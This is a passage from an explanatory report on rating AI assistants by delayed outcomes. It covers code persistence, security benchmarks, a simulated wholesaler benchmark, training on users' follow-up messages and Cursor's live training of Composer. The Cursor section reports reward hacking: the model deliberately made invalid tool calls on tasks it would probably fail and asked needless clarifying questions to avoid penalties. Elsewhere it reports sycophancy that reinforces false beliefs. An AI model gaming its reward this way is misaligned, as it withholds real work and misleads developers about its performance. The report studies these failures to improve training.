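The reason for an edit is just as easy to label wrongly. In the team's earlier study, a keyword search for "auth" matched the words "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits, so it counted many ordinary edits as preventive maintenance. When Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, the finding about corrective changes appeared with some labelling methods but not others.

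There is still a fair case that agents' code needs somewhat more repair, because the study of verified fixes reached a similar result using a different method. Line survival is much weaker evidence, which is a reason for caution about using persistence as a training signal. All of these studies cover public projects, and none recorded how favourably the person who merged a change had judged it, so they cannot show whether the changes reviewers liked best lasted longer than those they accepted reluctantly.

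### Security flaws in code that works

Ordinary use may not reveal a security flaw, because the program still does what its honest users want. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six models on 450 programming tasks, checking their code for both function and security. Five of the models passed the functional tests on about 90% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25%. A user who accepted its code whenever it passed the functional tests would have accepted a vulnerability about 72% of the time (65 of every 90 programs).

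Ordinary work should produce a much lower share of vulnerable code, because a security benchmark focuses on tasks where vulnerabilities are likely. The models also failed on different tasks. At least one of the six produced secure, working code for 44% of the tasks, so asking a second model to review the first one's code might catch some flaws.

Existing code also affects how secure an agent's new code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that every agent tested wrote less secure code in a C or C++ project when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. The experiments included two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A rater who saw only the new code could not tell that the surrounding code had affected it. For three slightly older models writing server software from scratch, a general instruction to follow good security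 practice made the code substantially more secure.

Results from real projects are less consistent. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned 7,703 public files that their owners credited to AI tools, over 90% of them to ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9%. Most of those files came from older tools. In Kraishan's data from the first half of 2025, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a risky pattern such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of human ones. In Xia and Miller's later sample, however, agents' changes introduced 14% more security warnings per line than human changes, and 51% more high-severity warnings.

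The two teams used different scanners, and Kraishan counted affected pull requests while Xia and Miller counted warnings per line, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss flaws that depend on context.

Confirmed vulnerabilities are stronger evidence but take longer to appear. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces publicly listed vulnerabilities back to AI-written code. By 24 March 2026 it had scanned 46,831 security notices and found 78 such vulnerabilities since May 2025, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Its monthly count rose from six in January to at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Like the list of invented court cases, this count has no denominator, so it does not give a rate. Careful review seems to shorten the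 time that flaws remain in the code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), an analysis of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, reports that flaws introduced by AI last longer and spread to more files when human review is shallow.

### Plans leave a poorer record

People rarely accept a plan for a trip, a study or a building project at one clear moment. They follow some of it, change the rest as they go and seldom write down which step failed. Even the result can be a poor guide to the plan's quality, as it was with the advice to the Kenyan business owners.

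Some flaws appear quickly and could be checked beforehand, such as a museum visit planned for a day the museum is closed. Others concern the plan as a whole. If a project has ten stages and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time, a reader may find every estimate reasonable, yet the chance that all ten finish on time is only about 35% if the delays are independent. A flaw in a research plan can go unnoticed even after the study is done. If a study compares two groups of 50 people and the true effect is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, it has about a 17% chance of detecting the effect. Most researchers who followed the plan would find nothing and might conclude that their idea was wrong. A statistician could find this flaw before the study began, but someone rating the plan for clarity and ambition would not.

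With a real plan, as with career advice, nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Simulation avoids this problem by running different decisions from the same starting point.

### Ninety days at a simulated wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts models in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler. The benchmark, SMB Bench, lasts 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with only its own notebook and the business records. It orders stock and decides whether to buy locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, to protect its six restaurant and catering customers from shortages.

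Mistakes take time to show. If a shelf sells out of its 40 boxes by noon, the records list 40 sales even if customers would have bought 60, so a buyer who trusts the records will order too little again. Restaurants that receive short deliveries reduce their orders over the following weeks. Emergency purchases keep those customers happy but use up the cash for ordinary stock. In some versions, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21, though every version looks the same on the first day.

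The simulator scores the whole period once, after the last day:

profit = sales − cost of goods − waste − compensation for short deliveries − running costs − allowance for lost customers

The final term penalizes the buyer for customers whose orders have shrunk, so a model cannot look successful by neglecting them near the end. Unsold stock that would spoil before anyone bought it also loses value. The researchers do not score individual decisions, but they can return to any morning, change what the model did and rerun the remaining days.

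They tested 16 recent models in 859 complete runs and compared them with three automatic buyers. The simplest buyer used a fixed rule to set orders based on the past 14 days of sales.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program that follows expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
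| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Only the three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average. The others sometimes failed to act on what they had worked out. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models in detail and found 136 cases in which a model had written down its own forecast of demand. In 107 of them, the model then stocked less than 60% of the amount it had forecast. They also studied 323 runs in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of these runs, the model connected falling orders with its own short deliveries, but in only 12 of those 69 did it also protect all six customers within three days.

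A rater who read only the notebook could reasonably approve a sound diagnosis, even though the purchases that followed ignored it. The researchers replayed 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted a need for more stock, this time placing the orders, and the business ended better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The team also tried to train a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better. Early attempts with a daily score for restocking single products raised that score but lowered the 90-day profit, because delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash make each morning's decisions affect later ones. A related model trained to copy 65,235 recorded actions from profitable runs also failed. It broke down in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the run it was continuing.

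The method that worked best used replayed outcomes:

1. The researchers restored a stronger model's recorded run to a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. The smaller model continued from there to day 90 four times, facing the same future events each time.
3. Each attempt scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training made the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all four attempts had the same score, the model learned nothing from them.

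A yes-or-no score worked better than a reward based on dollars of profit. The dollar reward counted a crashed attempt as a $65,000 loss, which made even bad attempts from the same morning look excellent. The share of attempts that ran to completion fell from 100% to 69% under the dollar reward, compared with 94% under the yes-or-no score.

The researchers then tested the model on a business it had never seen, with the same instructions before and after training. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of that difference was $1,133, so chance could easily explain it. Its behaviour changed more clearly, with withdrawals of customer protection falling from 5.8 per run to one. The number of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. The model was no better at recognising that sales understate demand when stock runs out, which it already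 did about 85% of the time.

Steadier protection led the trained model to keep too little stock. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, often when cheaper wholesale offers were open, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190. Training had run for only four rounds of 16 attempts, and every attempt began on day 60 or later, so the model had little chance to learn from the early decisions that cause late shortages.

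SMB Bench covers one kind of business, and the researchers kept only the delayed effects that made a material difference to profit. They ran the final test of their trained model on a single unseen business. Nobody has yet asked people to rate the models' plans as they were written and compared those ratings with the final profits, but the recorded runs are public, so the comparison is possible.

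## Using the user's next messages as a rating

Most of an assistant's answers leave no record like the 90 days of business decisions that a simulator can replay, but users often reply to them. A programmer pastes an error message into the chat, a student asks for a simpler explanation, or someone types "thanks" and leaves. A follow-up signal is evidence about a response taken from messages like these. It is easy to collect because many developers already store the conversations, and it comes from people who needed the answer, whereas paid raters usually don't need it. The user has also had some time to try the answer, so they can report a result in a follow-up that they couldn't in an immediate rating.

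### From a reply to a training example

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, give the example of a user who asked ChatGPT how to structure and write a piece of literature and found the response too basic. A developer can turn that exchange into training data in four steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and finds the user's reaction, "could write it more precisely and not too elementary?"
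2. The model classifies the reaction, here as a request for a revision, which counts as dissatisfaction.
3. A model summarises what the user wanted and writes a new response to the original question, with that summary in its instructions. The new response becomes the chosen half of a preference pair, and the one the user disliked becomes the rejected half.
4. The developer trains the assistant on many such pairs, usually with direct preference optimisation.

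Some developers skip the pair and train the assistant to imitate the new response. Others use the reactions to train a reward model.

Everything after the second step depends on the classification. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort reactions into five kinds and treat any other message, including a change of subject, as ordinary conversation.

| Reaction | Example | What a developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
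| Correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | The response was wrong, and how to fix it |
| Complaint without a correction | "That is incorrect" | The response was wrong somewhere |
| Rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | The response missed the request |
| Doubt | "Are you sure?" | The user doesn't trust the response, rightly or wrongly |
| Thanks or praise | "That worked" | The user is satisfied for now |
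| New topic | An unrelated request | Nothing clear |

Estimates of how often users react vary widely, even for the same conversations. Four teams analysed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 look for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and it found at least one in 12.8% of the conversations with more than one exchange. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a judgement of the previous response in about 18% of follow-up messages, while *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found one in about 45%. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 of the conversations themselves and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

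The teams differed on which messages they counted as feedback. A request for more detail, for instance, could be a complaint or simply the next question. Automatic classifiers also miss much of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had labelled as feedback by hand. All four teams found that praise is rare, at 1 or 2% of messages in the three larger analyses, so in practice a model trained this way learns mostly from complaints.

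### Preference pairs from complaints

Shi and colleagues built 20,281 preference pairs from WildChat. ChatGPT had written the rejected responses in the original conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the chosen ones. Because some users ask for harmful things, the researchers added an instruction to keep each new response safe. In a second version of the dataset, the model in training wrote both responses. Smaller models often failed to write what the user had asked for, so the researchers discarded pairs in which GPT-4 judging showed no improvement.

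The researchers trained three small open models on the WildFeedback pairs and compared them with copies trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judges which responses are better, without user feedback. In one test, AlpacaEval 2, a model judge compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. The score of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with the GPT-4o version of WildFeedback and to 32.5% with UltraFeedback. Across the three models and two versions, WildFeedback beat UltraFeedback by 1.3 to 4.3 points in five comparisons and trailed it by 1.2 points in the sixth.

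Most of the improvement therefore didn't require user feedback. The remaining few points may not come from the complaints either, since the two datasets also contain different requests. In the GPT-4o version, the chosen response comes from a newer model than the rejected one, so training on these pairs may teach the assistant to write like GPT-4o as well as to do what the user asked.

On 540 held-out requests from WildChat, a GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When the judge also had a list of what the user had wanted, those figures were 50.8% and 38.0%. Without the list, the judge gave less credit for meeting the user's wishes, and the same weakness appears in the later dispute over whether follow-up signals work.

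### Rewrites and personas at Meta

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. Both of its forms use a persona, which is a short summary of one user's preferences that a model writes from that user's past conversations. For example, the persona might record that the user likes numbers and concrete evidence.

The first form, user-guided rewrites, starts from a message in which the user tries again and gives some feedback. The model revises its earlier response using that feedback, and the researchers pair the revision with the original. The second form, user-based rewards, covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 responses, a reward model scores them taking the persona into account, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair.

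The researchers applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a control. One control rewrote responses without seeing the earlier response or the user's feedback, and the other used the same reward model without a persona. For the main test, they set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read the user's earlier conversations, then judged whether the user would prefer the new response to ChatGPT's original one.

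| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Reading the feedback added 5.7 points on the users' own conversations but only about one point on the two general benchmarks. The persona had a similar effect. Follow-up messages seem to help an assistant suit particular people more than they help it answer strangers' questions. In the main test, o3 predicted how a user would rate a response on reading it, so a higher score means only a better predicted immediate rating. In a separate study, ten people preferred the two trained models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of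 comparisons, but they didn't compare them with the controls.

Much of the gain depended on a filter. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, then applied a general quality check. With the filter, guided rewrites improved results by 23.4 points on the users' conversations and 17.7 on the general benchmarks. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points. Raw complaints are evidently a poor training signal, since users may contradict their earlier request or ask for something harmful. But the filter relies on a conventional reward model. If a user corrects a plausible mistake and the reward model scores the mistake higher, the filter discards the correction, which could bring back errors that follow-up messages might have caught.

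To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new assistant responses to fit them. Each complaint in the data is therefore paired with a response the user never saw, which may be one reason the unfiltered signal was so weak.

The researchers also reported that the average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback there came from simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution. They knew which step was wrong because human experts had already marked it, whereas a person who asks for help with a proof often cannot find the error.

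### Does the content of a complaint help?

A complaint could help training by marking a request that the assistant handled badly and by showing what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested both uses with conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to requests that had drawn complaints, once without the complaint and once with it. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set or the other. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

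| Conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, from scratch → with complaint | WildBench, from scratch → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three out of four cases on short questions but lowered the score every time on long ones, once by 20 points. On WildBench, new responses to randomly chosen requests did at least as well as new responses to requests that had drawn complaints. A simpler method, which encourages responses that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints, improved Mistral in most tests but made Vicuna worse on WildBench.

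Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback works and the judges are at fault. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise each criticised response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Gemini's revisions did so 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen, the figures were 53% and 26%.

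The direction of the effect these percentages show is believable, but its size on real data is uncertain. A model that hasn't seen the complaint has to guess what the user objected to, so some gap is almost guaranteed. People who checked a sample of the real cases also agreed poorly with the checking model, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The evidence from deliberately damaged answers is stronger. The team also tested 2,000 of these, like the one with the incomplete database command, and people agreed much more closely with the checking model on them (kappa 0.81). Gemini repaired 95.6% of the faults when told how and 86.3% when asked only to improve the answer. Being told how raised Qwen's repair rate by more than 30 points. Saying only "wrong" also helped, by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, so a complaint has some value even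 without an explanation.

The team then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions. In 205 planted cases, only the revision made with feedback had repaired the fault, and the judge chose it just 55% of the time. In the 215 comparable real cases it did so 34% of the time, though agreement on what counts as a repair was so weak that some of its other choices may have been right. The judge could detect the faults, since it chose the original answer at least 96% of the time when comparing it with a damaged copy that was otherwise nearly identical. It failed when both answers had been rewritten, apparently because improvements in style outweighed a small but decisive correction.

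That answers part of the case made by Liu and colleagues. They had also compared new responses directly, using a reward model. It scored the responses written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases when the complaint was left out of its input, and in 48% when it was included. A bias towards polish could explain much of this result. It explains the losses on WildBench less convincingly, because the judge there was scoring answers to new questions, which involved no particular correction that it could miss.

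The more likely cause there is how the training data paired requests with answers. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues' method would train the model to give the vegan recipe in response to the first message alone. Thousands of such examples could teach a model to add requirements that nobody has stated, which would hurt most on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the vegan recipe as an example of feedback that a developer shouldn't apply to everyone. Before their test on real conversations, they had a model remove such cases, and it judged only 47.9% of the complaints relevant to other people asking the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample.

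Nobody has shown that this filter would reverse the WildBench losses, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did no training. The two sets of results are compatible if a complaint is good evidence about how to fix one answer for one user and much weaker evidence about how to answer everyone. The small gains on general benchmarks at Meta also fit this explanation. A developer who wants to use complaints in general training should at least remove the personal ones, and should test the result with something other than a model's preference, such as code tests or expert checks.

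### Silence, politeness and correct refusals

Most follow-up messages don't evaluate the previous response. In Peng and colleagues' sample, 82% were neutral, and about 86% of those were unrelated new requests. Someone who changes the subject may have got what they needed or may have given up. The last response in a conversation has no follow-up, and it is often the one the user acts on. In Jin and colleagues' count, first messages made up 27% of all user messages. Each conversation has one first message and one last response, so more than a quarter of the responses had no follow-up.

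The people who react are not typical either. Shi and colleagues found that users were about twice as likely to give written feedback when dissatisfied, and they warn that their dataset may represent a minority of users. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

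Correct refusals cause the opposite error, because they draw complaints. Peng and colleagues measured the effect while training a reward model directly on user reactions. They sorted reactions into five levels, dropped the neutral one and numbered the rest from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), which left 186,000 examples. For each response, the model estimates the chance that the reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these chances, so a response with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. The scores have a fixed scale, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, where only differences matter, so a developer can compare answers to different questions.

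The researchers used a model to find complaints about justified refusals, and it found 572, or about 0.3% of the data. They then trained reward models with and without relabelling these complaints. With relabelling, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a correct refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without it. A few hundred complaints were therefore enough to train the model against refusing. But relabelling also reduced the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

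After this cleaning, the larger reward model scored 69.7% on a test that pits factual accuracy against attractive style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would give users' next messages an advantage over ratings. Their model may also have done better because it was built on a newer base model than most of the others.

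Their decision to count a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, level 3 out of 4, deserves more suspicion. Shi and colleagues also count following the assistant's suggestions and sharing personal details as signs of satisfaction, although they built their pairs from complaints. If the assistant has just encouraged a user to believe that a colleague is spying on them, the user will probably ask eager questions, reveal more and follow the advice. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. A reward model trained on engagement could also favour the responses these users rated highly.

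Polite users are hard to read too. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied very small models that worked as shopping assistants for simulated users and trained each night on the day's apparent successes. A second model judged from the user's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. One user asked for loafers in size 6.5 under $60, the assistant bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying. The second model rated this as full approval. Three of the five assistants in that experiment trained on one to three such thank-yous on the first night, then stopped buying almost entirely and never recovered.

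Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook users giving up or complaining politely for success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five assistants stayed close to one trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had lost most of what they had learned. They were getting only about two lessons a day, though Kongsilp did not establish that this caused the decline. A large model has far more data and would not collapse over a few bad examples, but its developers would still have to choose between many doubtful labels and few reliable ones.

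### Faults that nobody mentions

Better classification cannot recover a complaint that the user never made. Suppose, as in the earlier audit, an assistant gives 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones. Users notice 90 of the wrong answers during the conversation and complain about 60 of them. They also complain about 17 of the right answers. Of the 77 complaints, 78% are justified, so the signal looks reliable, but 90 of the 150 wrong answers receive no complaint.

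If training then removed every error that had drawn a complaint, the error rate would fall from 15% to 9%. But users would notice only 30 of the 90 remaining errors, or a third, compared with 60% before training, so the next round of complaints would lead to fewer corrections. The remaining mistakes would mostly be convincing ones. This problem is milder than the one with immediate ratings, since nothing here rewards the assistant for hiding an error, but in both cases users become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

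How much users notice depends on what they can see. Kongsilp tested this with a customer-service benchmark in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot view. The second model correctly judged that the customers were pleased, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as successes were failures. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it even though it had not completed the task. On airline tasks, customers seemed satisfied after 30% of the failures and 6% of the successes, perhaps because the right response was sometimes to refuse the request.

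The larger of the two models Kongsilp trained in this way went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% in 30 days. A copy trained on the true outcomes also dropped, to 13%, so part of that fall had another cause. Each condition had only three runs. Still, the accepted conversations included failures because customers did not have the information to recognize them, not because their messages were misread.

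The user's next messages can reflect a consequence only if the user sees it before the conversation ends. Code is the most favourable case. If an assistant names the wrong library, the programmer's next message may contain the resulting error, which is better evidence than any opinion about the code. But if a command deletes every customer account without producing an error, the programmer may well thank the assistant before noticing the loss.

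Most advice is more like the second case. The television shopper who hears that two sets have 8K resolution might ask about delivery, which a classifier could count as satisfied engagement. A traveller with a faulty itinerary might ask for restaurants near a museum that will be closed that day. Both reactions reflect foresight value, as an immediate rating would, because the user still believes the assistant. Some users return to the same conversation and describe what happened, as a few did in the Claude data. But anyone who discovers the fault a week later may start a new conversation or say nothing, and a method that uses only the original conversation will have recorded the answer as a success.

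## Rating by outcomes observed hours, weeks or months later

To catch a fault that a user discovers a week later, a developer has to wait and then either ask the user for a rating or measure what happened. Suppose a user asks an assistant to rewrite a CV. That evening, the user has an opinion of the new version. Over the next six weeks, employers may or may not invite the user to interviews. After six months the user may have a job, and a year later may be glad or sorry to have taken it. A developer could base a rating on any of these, and the choice affects how long to wait, whom to ask, what to compare the result with and how much of it to credit to the assistant.

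### What a developer has to decide

Later outcomes usually matter more to the user, but they also have more causes. A CV strongly affects whether someone gets an interview, but it has less effect on whether they get the job and very little on whether they like their manager. For a request for help with a CV, interviews are therefore probably the best outcome to record, although hardly anyone wants interviews for their own sake. Other outcomes are easy to record but are poor measures of whether the assistant helped. Online platforms often track whether people come back, but participants in the experiments by Cheng's group were more willing to return to an assistant that took their side, and a user whose CV got them a job may have no reason to return.

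How long to wait before rating a response depends on how soon its outcome is known. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live use, the editor reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab to accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. That is enough time to see whether a line of code looks right, but far too little to find out whether it works. Even six weeks might be too short to judge a CV in a profession that hires slowly, and a developer who stopped tracking results then would count later successes as failures.

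For most advice, the developer has to ask the user, because nobody else knows what happened. The answer also needs a comparison, since some people get interviews with their old CV, and the British trial of personal advice showed that people who follow any advice can easily look better off. Even a rough comparison can be useful, as one run in the simulated wholesale business built by Bansal and colleagues shows. On day 2, Gemini 4 Argon began protecting two of its six customers from short deliveries. By day 10, the other four had cut their orders by almost half while the protected two had not, and the model extended protection to all six that morning. In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch protection on until day 71.

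The hardest part is working out what caused an outcome. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed, the isolation may have driven the user to the assistant, or both. A control group can separate these explanations, but it measures only the effect of the assistant as a whole. If the CV user also asked about salaries, references and interview questions, the developer still doesn't know which reply helped. One solution is to vary a single reply at random and treat users the same in every other way, so that any difference in average outcomes starts with that reply.

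### Do people who finish the task give better ratings?

In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with progress on real tasks. Their assistant guided Alexa users in the United States through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs for a year, and invited them to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. After the researchers removed very short and off-topic conversations, about 30,000 remained. Users had rated just over 5,000 of these (16.7%).

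The average rating was 3.44. Users who never started a task gave an average of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who completed one gave 4.17. But completion and ratings were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so some users who completed a task gave low ratings and many who never started one gave high ratings.

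Users who liked the assistant from the start may have been more willing to carry on, so the gap between 3.05 and 4.17 doesn't prove that it earned higher ratings by getting people to the end. Completion also meant only that the conversation had reached the last step, and nobody checked the dish or the shelf.

The researchers also tested whether outsiders could predict the users' ratings. Three annotators read 100 of the conversations and rated each one as they thought the user would. With ratings grouped into positive (3 or more) and negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. The sample contained 20 conversations at each of the five rating levels, so calling every conversation positive would have matched the users 60% of the time.

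### Cursor's live training

Cursor, which makes a programming editor with built-in AI, has published the clearest example of training a working product on what users do after a response. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer. The post appeared in March 2026, according to the data-science site Daily Dose of DS. Each cycle takes about five hours:

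1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users and collects billions of tokens from their work with it.
2. It turns their behaviour into rewards, for example by checking whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up.
3. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

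Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Most coding models train in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Live training avoids this problem because the users are real. Fast feedback also helps because it applies to the model in training rather than an older one. If Cursor kept releasing versions every five hours but waited 60 days for outcomes, the feedback would apply to a model 288 versions old.

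Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a randomised test among users who let the editor choose the model. One version's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its responses arrived 10.3% faster. The company doesn't give the underlying rates or a margin of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change, it would raise a rate of 60%, for example, to 61.4%.

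Cursor also rewards the kind of behaviour that the first two measures track, so the test shows that training changed the behaviour it was meant to change. It doesn't show whether the code worked better a month later. In the study of merged agent code by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes made within 30 days came after the first week, too late for a signal that arrives within an hour to capture. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that version's gains over Composer 2 to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods, so live training is at most one part of the model's progress.

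Cursor found two cases of reward hacking. Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. If a kept edit earns 1, a rejected one earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, attempting the task earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, so that in this example they earn −1, less than attempting the task.

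In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise excessive asking. Without a change to the reward, the proportion of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through routine monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but did not publish the new formula.

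Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when a model fails them. That is fair for failures that users notice within the hour. But in both of these cases, Composer exploited a missing outcome that the reward scored as neutral. Delayed ratings of advice would have far more missing outcomes. If a developer ignores everyone who doesn't report back, an assistant can raise its average rating by giving advice too vague for anyone to test. Counting silence as failure would penalise good advice whenever a satisfied user didn't reply.

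### Early measurements that stand in for late ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used to predict an outcome that takes too long to observe. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure the size of a tumour because survival takes years to establish. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements into one prediction of the late outcome:

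index = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, X is what the researcher knew about each person beforehand, and E[Y | S, X] is the average of Y among people with the same S and X. The method needs both older records that show how early measurements relate to late outcomes and a new experiment that shows how the treatment changes the early measurements. The older records need not involve the new treatment.

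Suppose older records of job-seekers show that each interview in the first six weeks is associated with an 8-percentage-point higher chance of having a job a year later, and that finishing a short course is associated with a further 10 points. A new version of the assistant raises the average number of interviews from 1.0 to 1.5 and the proportion of people who finish a course from 20% to 30%. The index predicts that employment after a year will rise by 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 percentage points, and the developer has this estimate after six weeks.

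That estimate is correct only under three assumptions. The two versions must have comparable users, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must capture the whole effect of the assistant on later employment. And the link between early and late outcomes must be the same for the new users as for the people in the older records.

The assumption about the whole effect is the most likely to fail for an AI assistant. If the new version gets people more interviews by exaggerating their experience, the index will predict more jobs, even if employers find out and reject the candidates. The mistake can't be detected from the two sets of data, because neither includes people who used the new assistant and whose results a year later are known.

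Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them from its early results, using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to link early and late outcomes. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the programme's true effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the full results, because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

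They propose building a library that records which early measurements have correctly predicted which late outcomes in several studies, because they don't expect anyone to trust an index after one success. Developers of assistants have no such public library for career, medical or personal advice.

### When the early measurement points the wrong way

A surrogate can mislead even about whether a change helps or harms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes an example from Facebook. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality measures, including some against clickbait, from the formula that ranked posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other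 users. YouTube found the reverse when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

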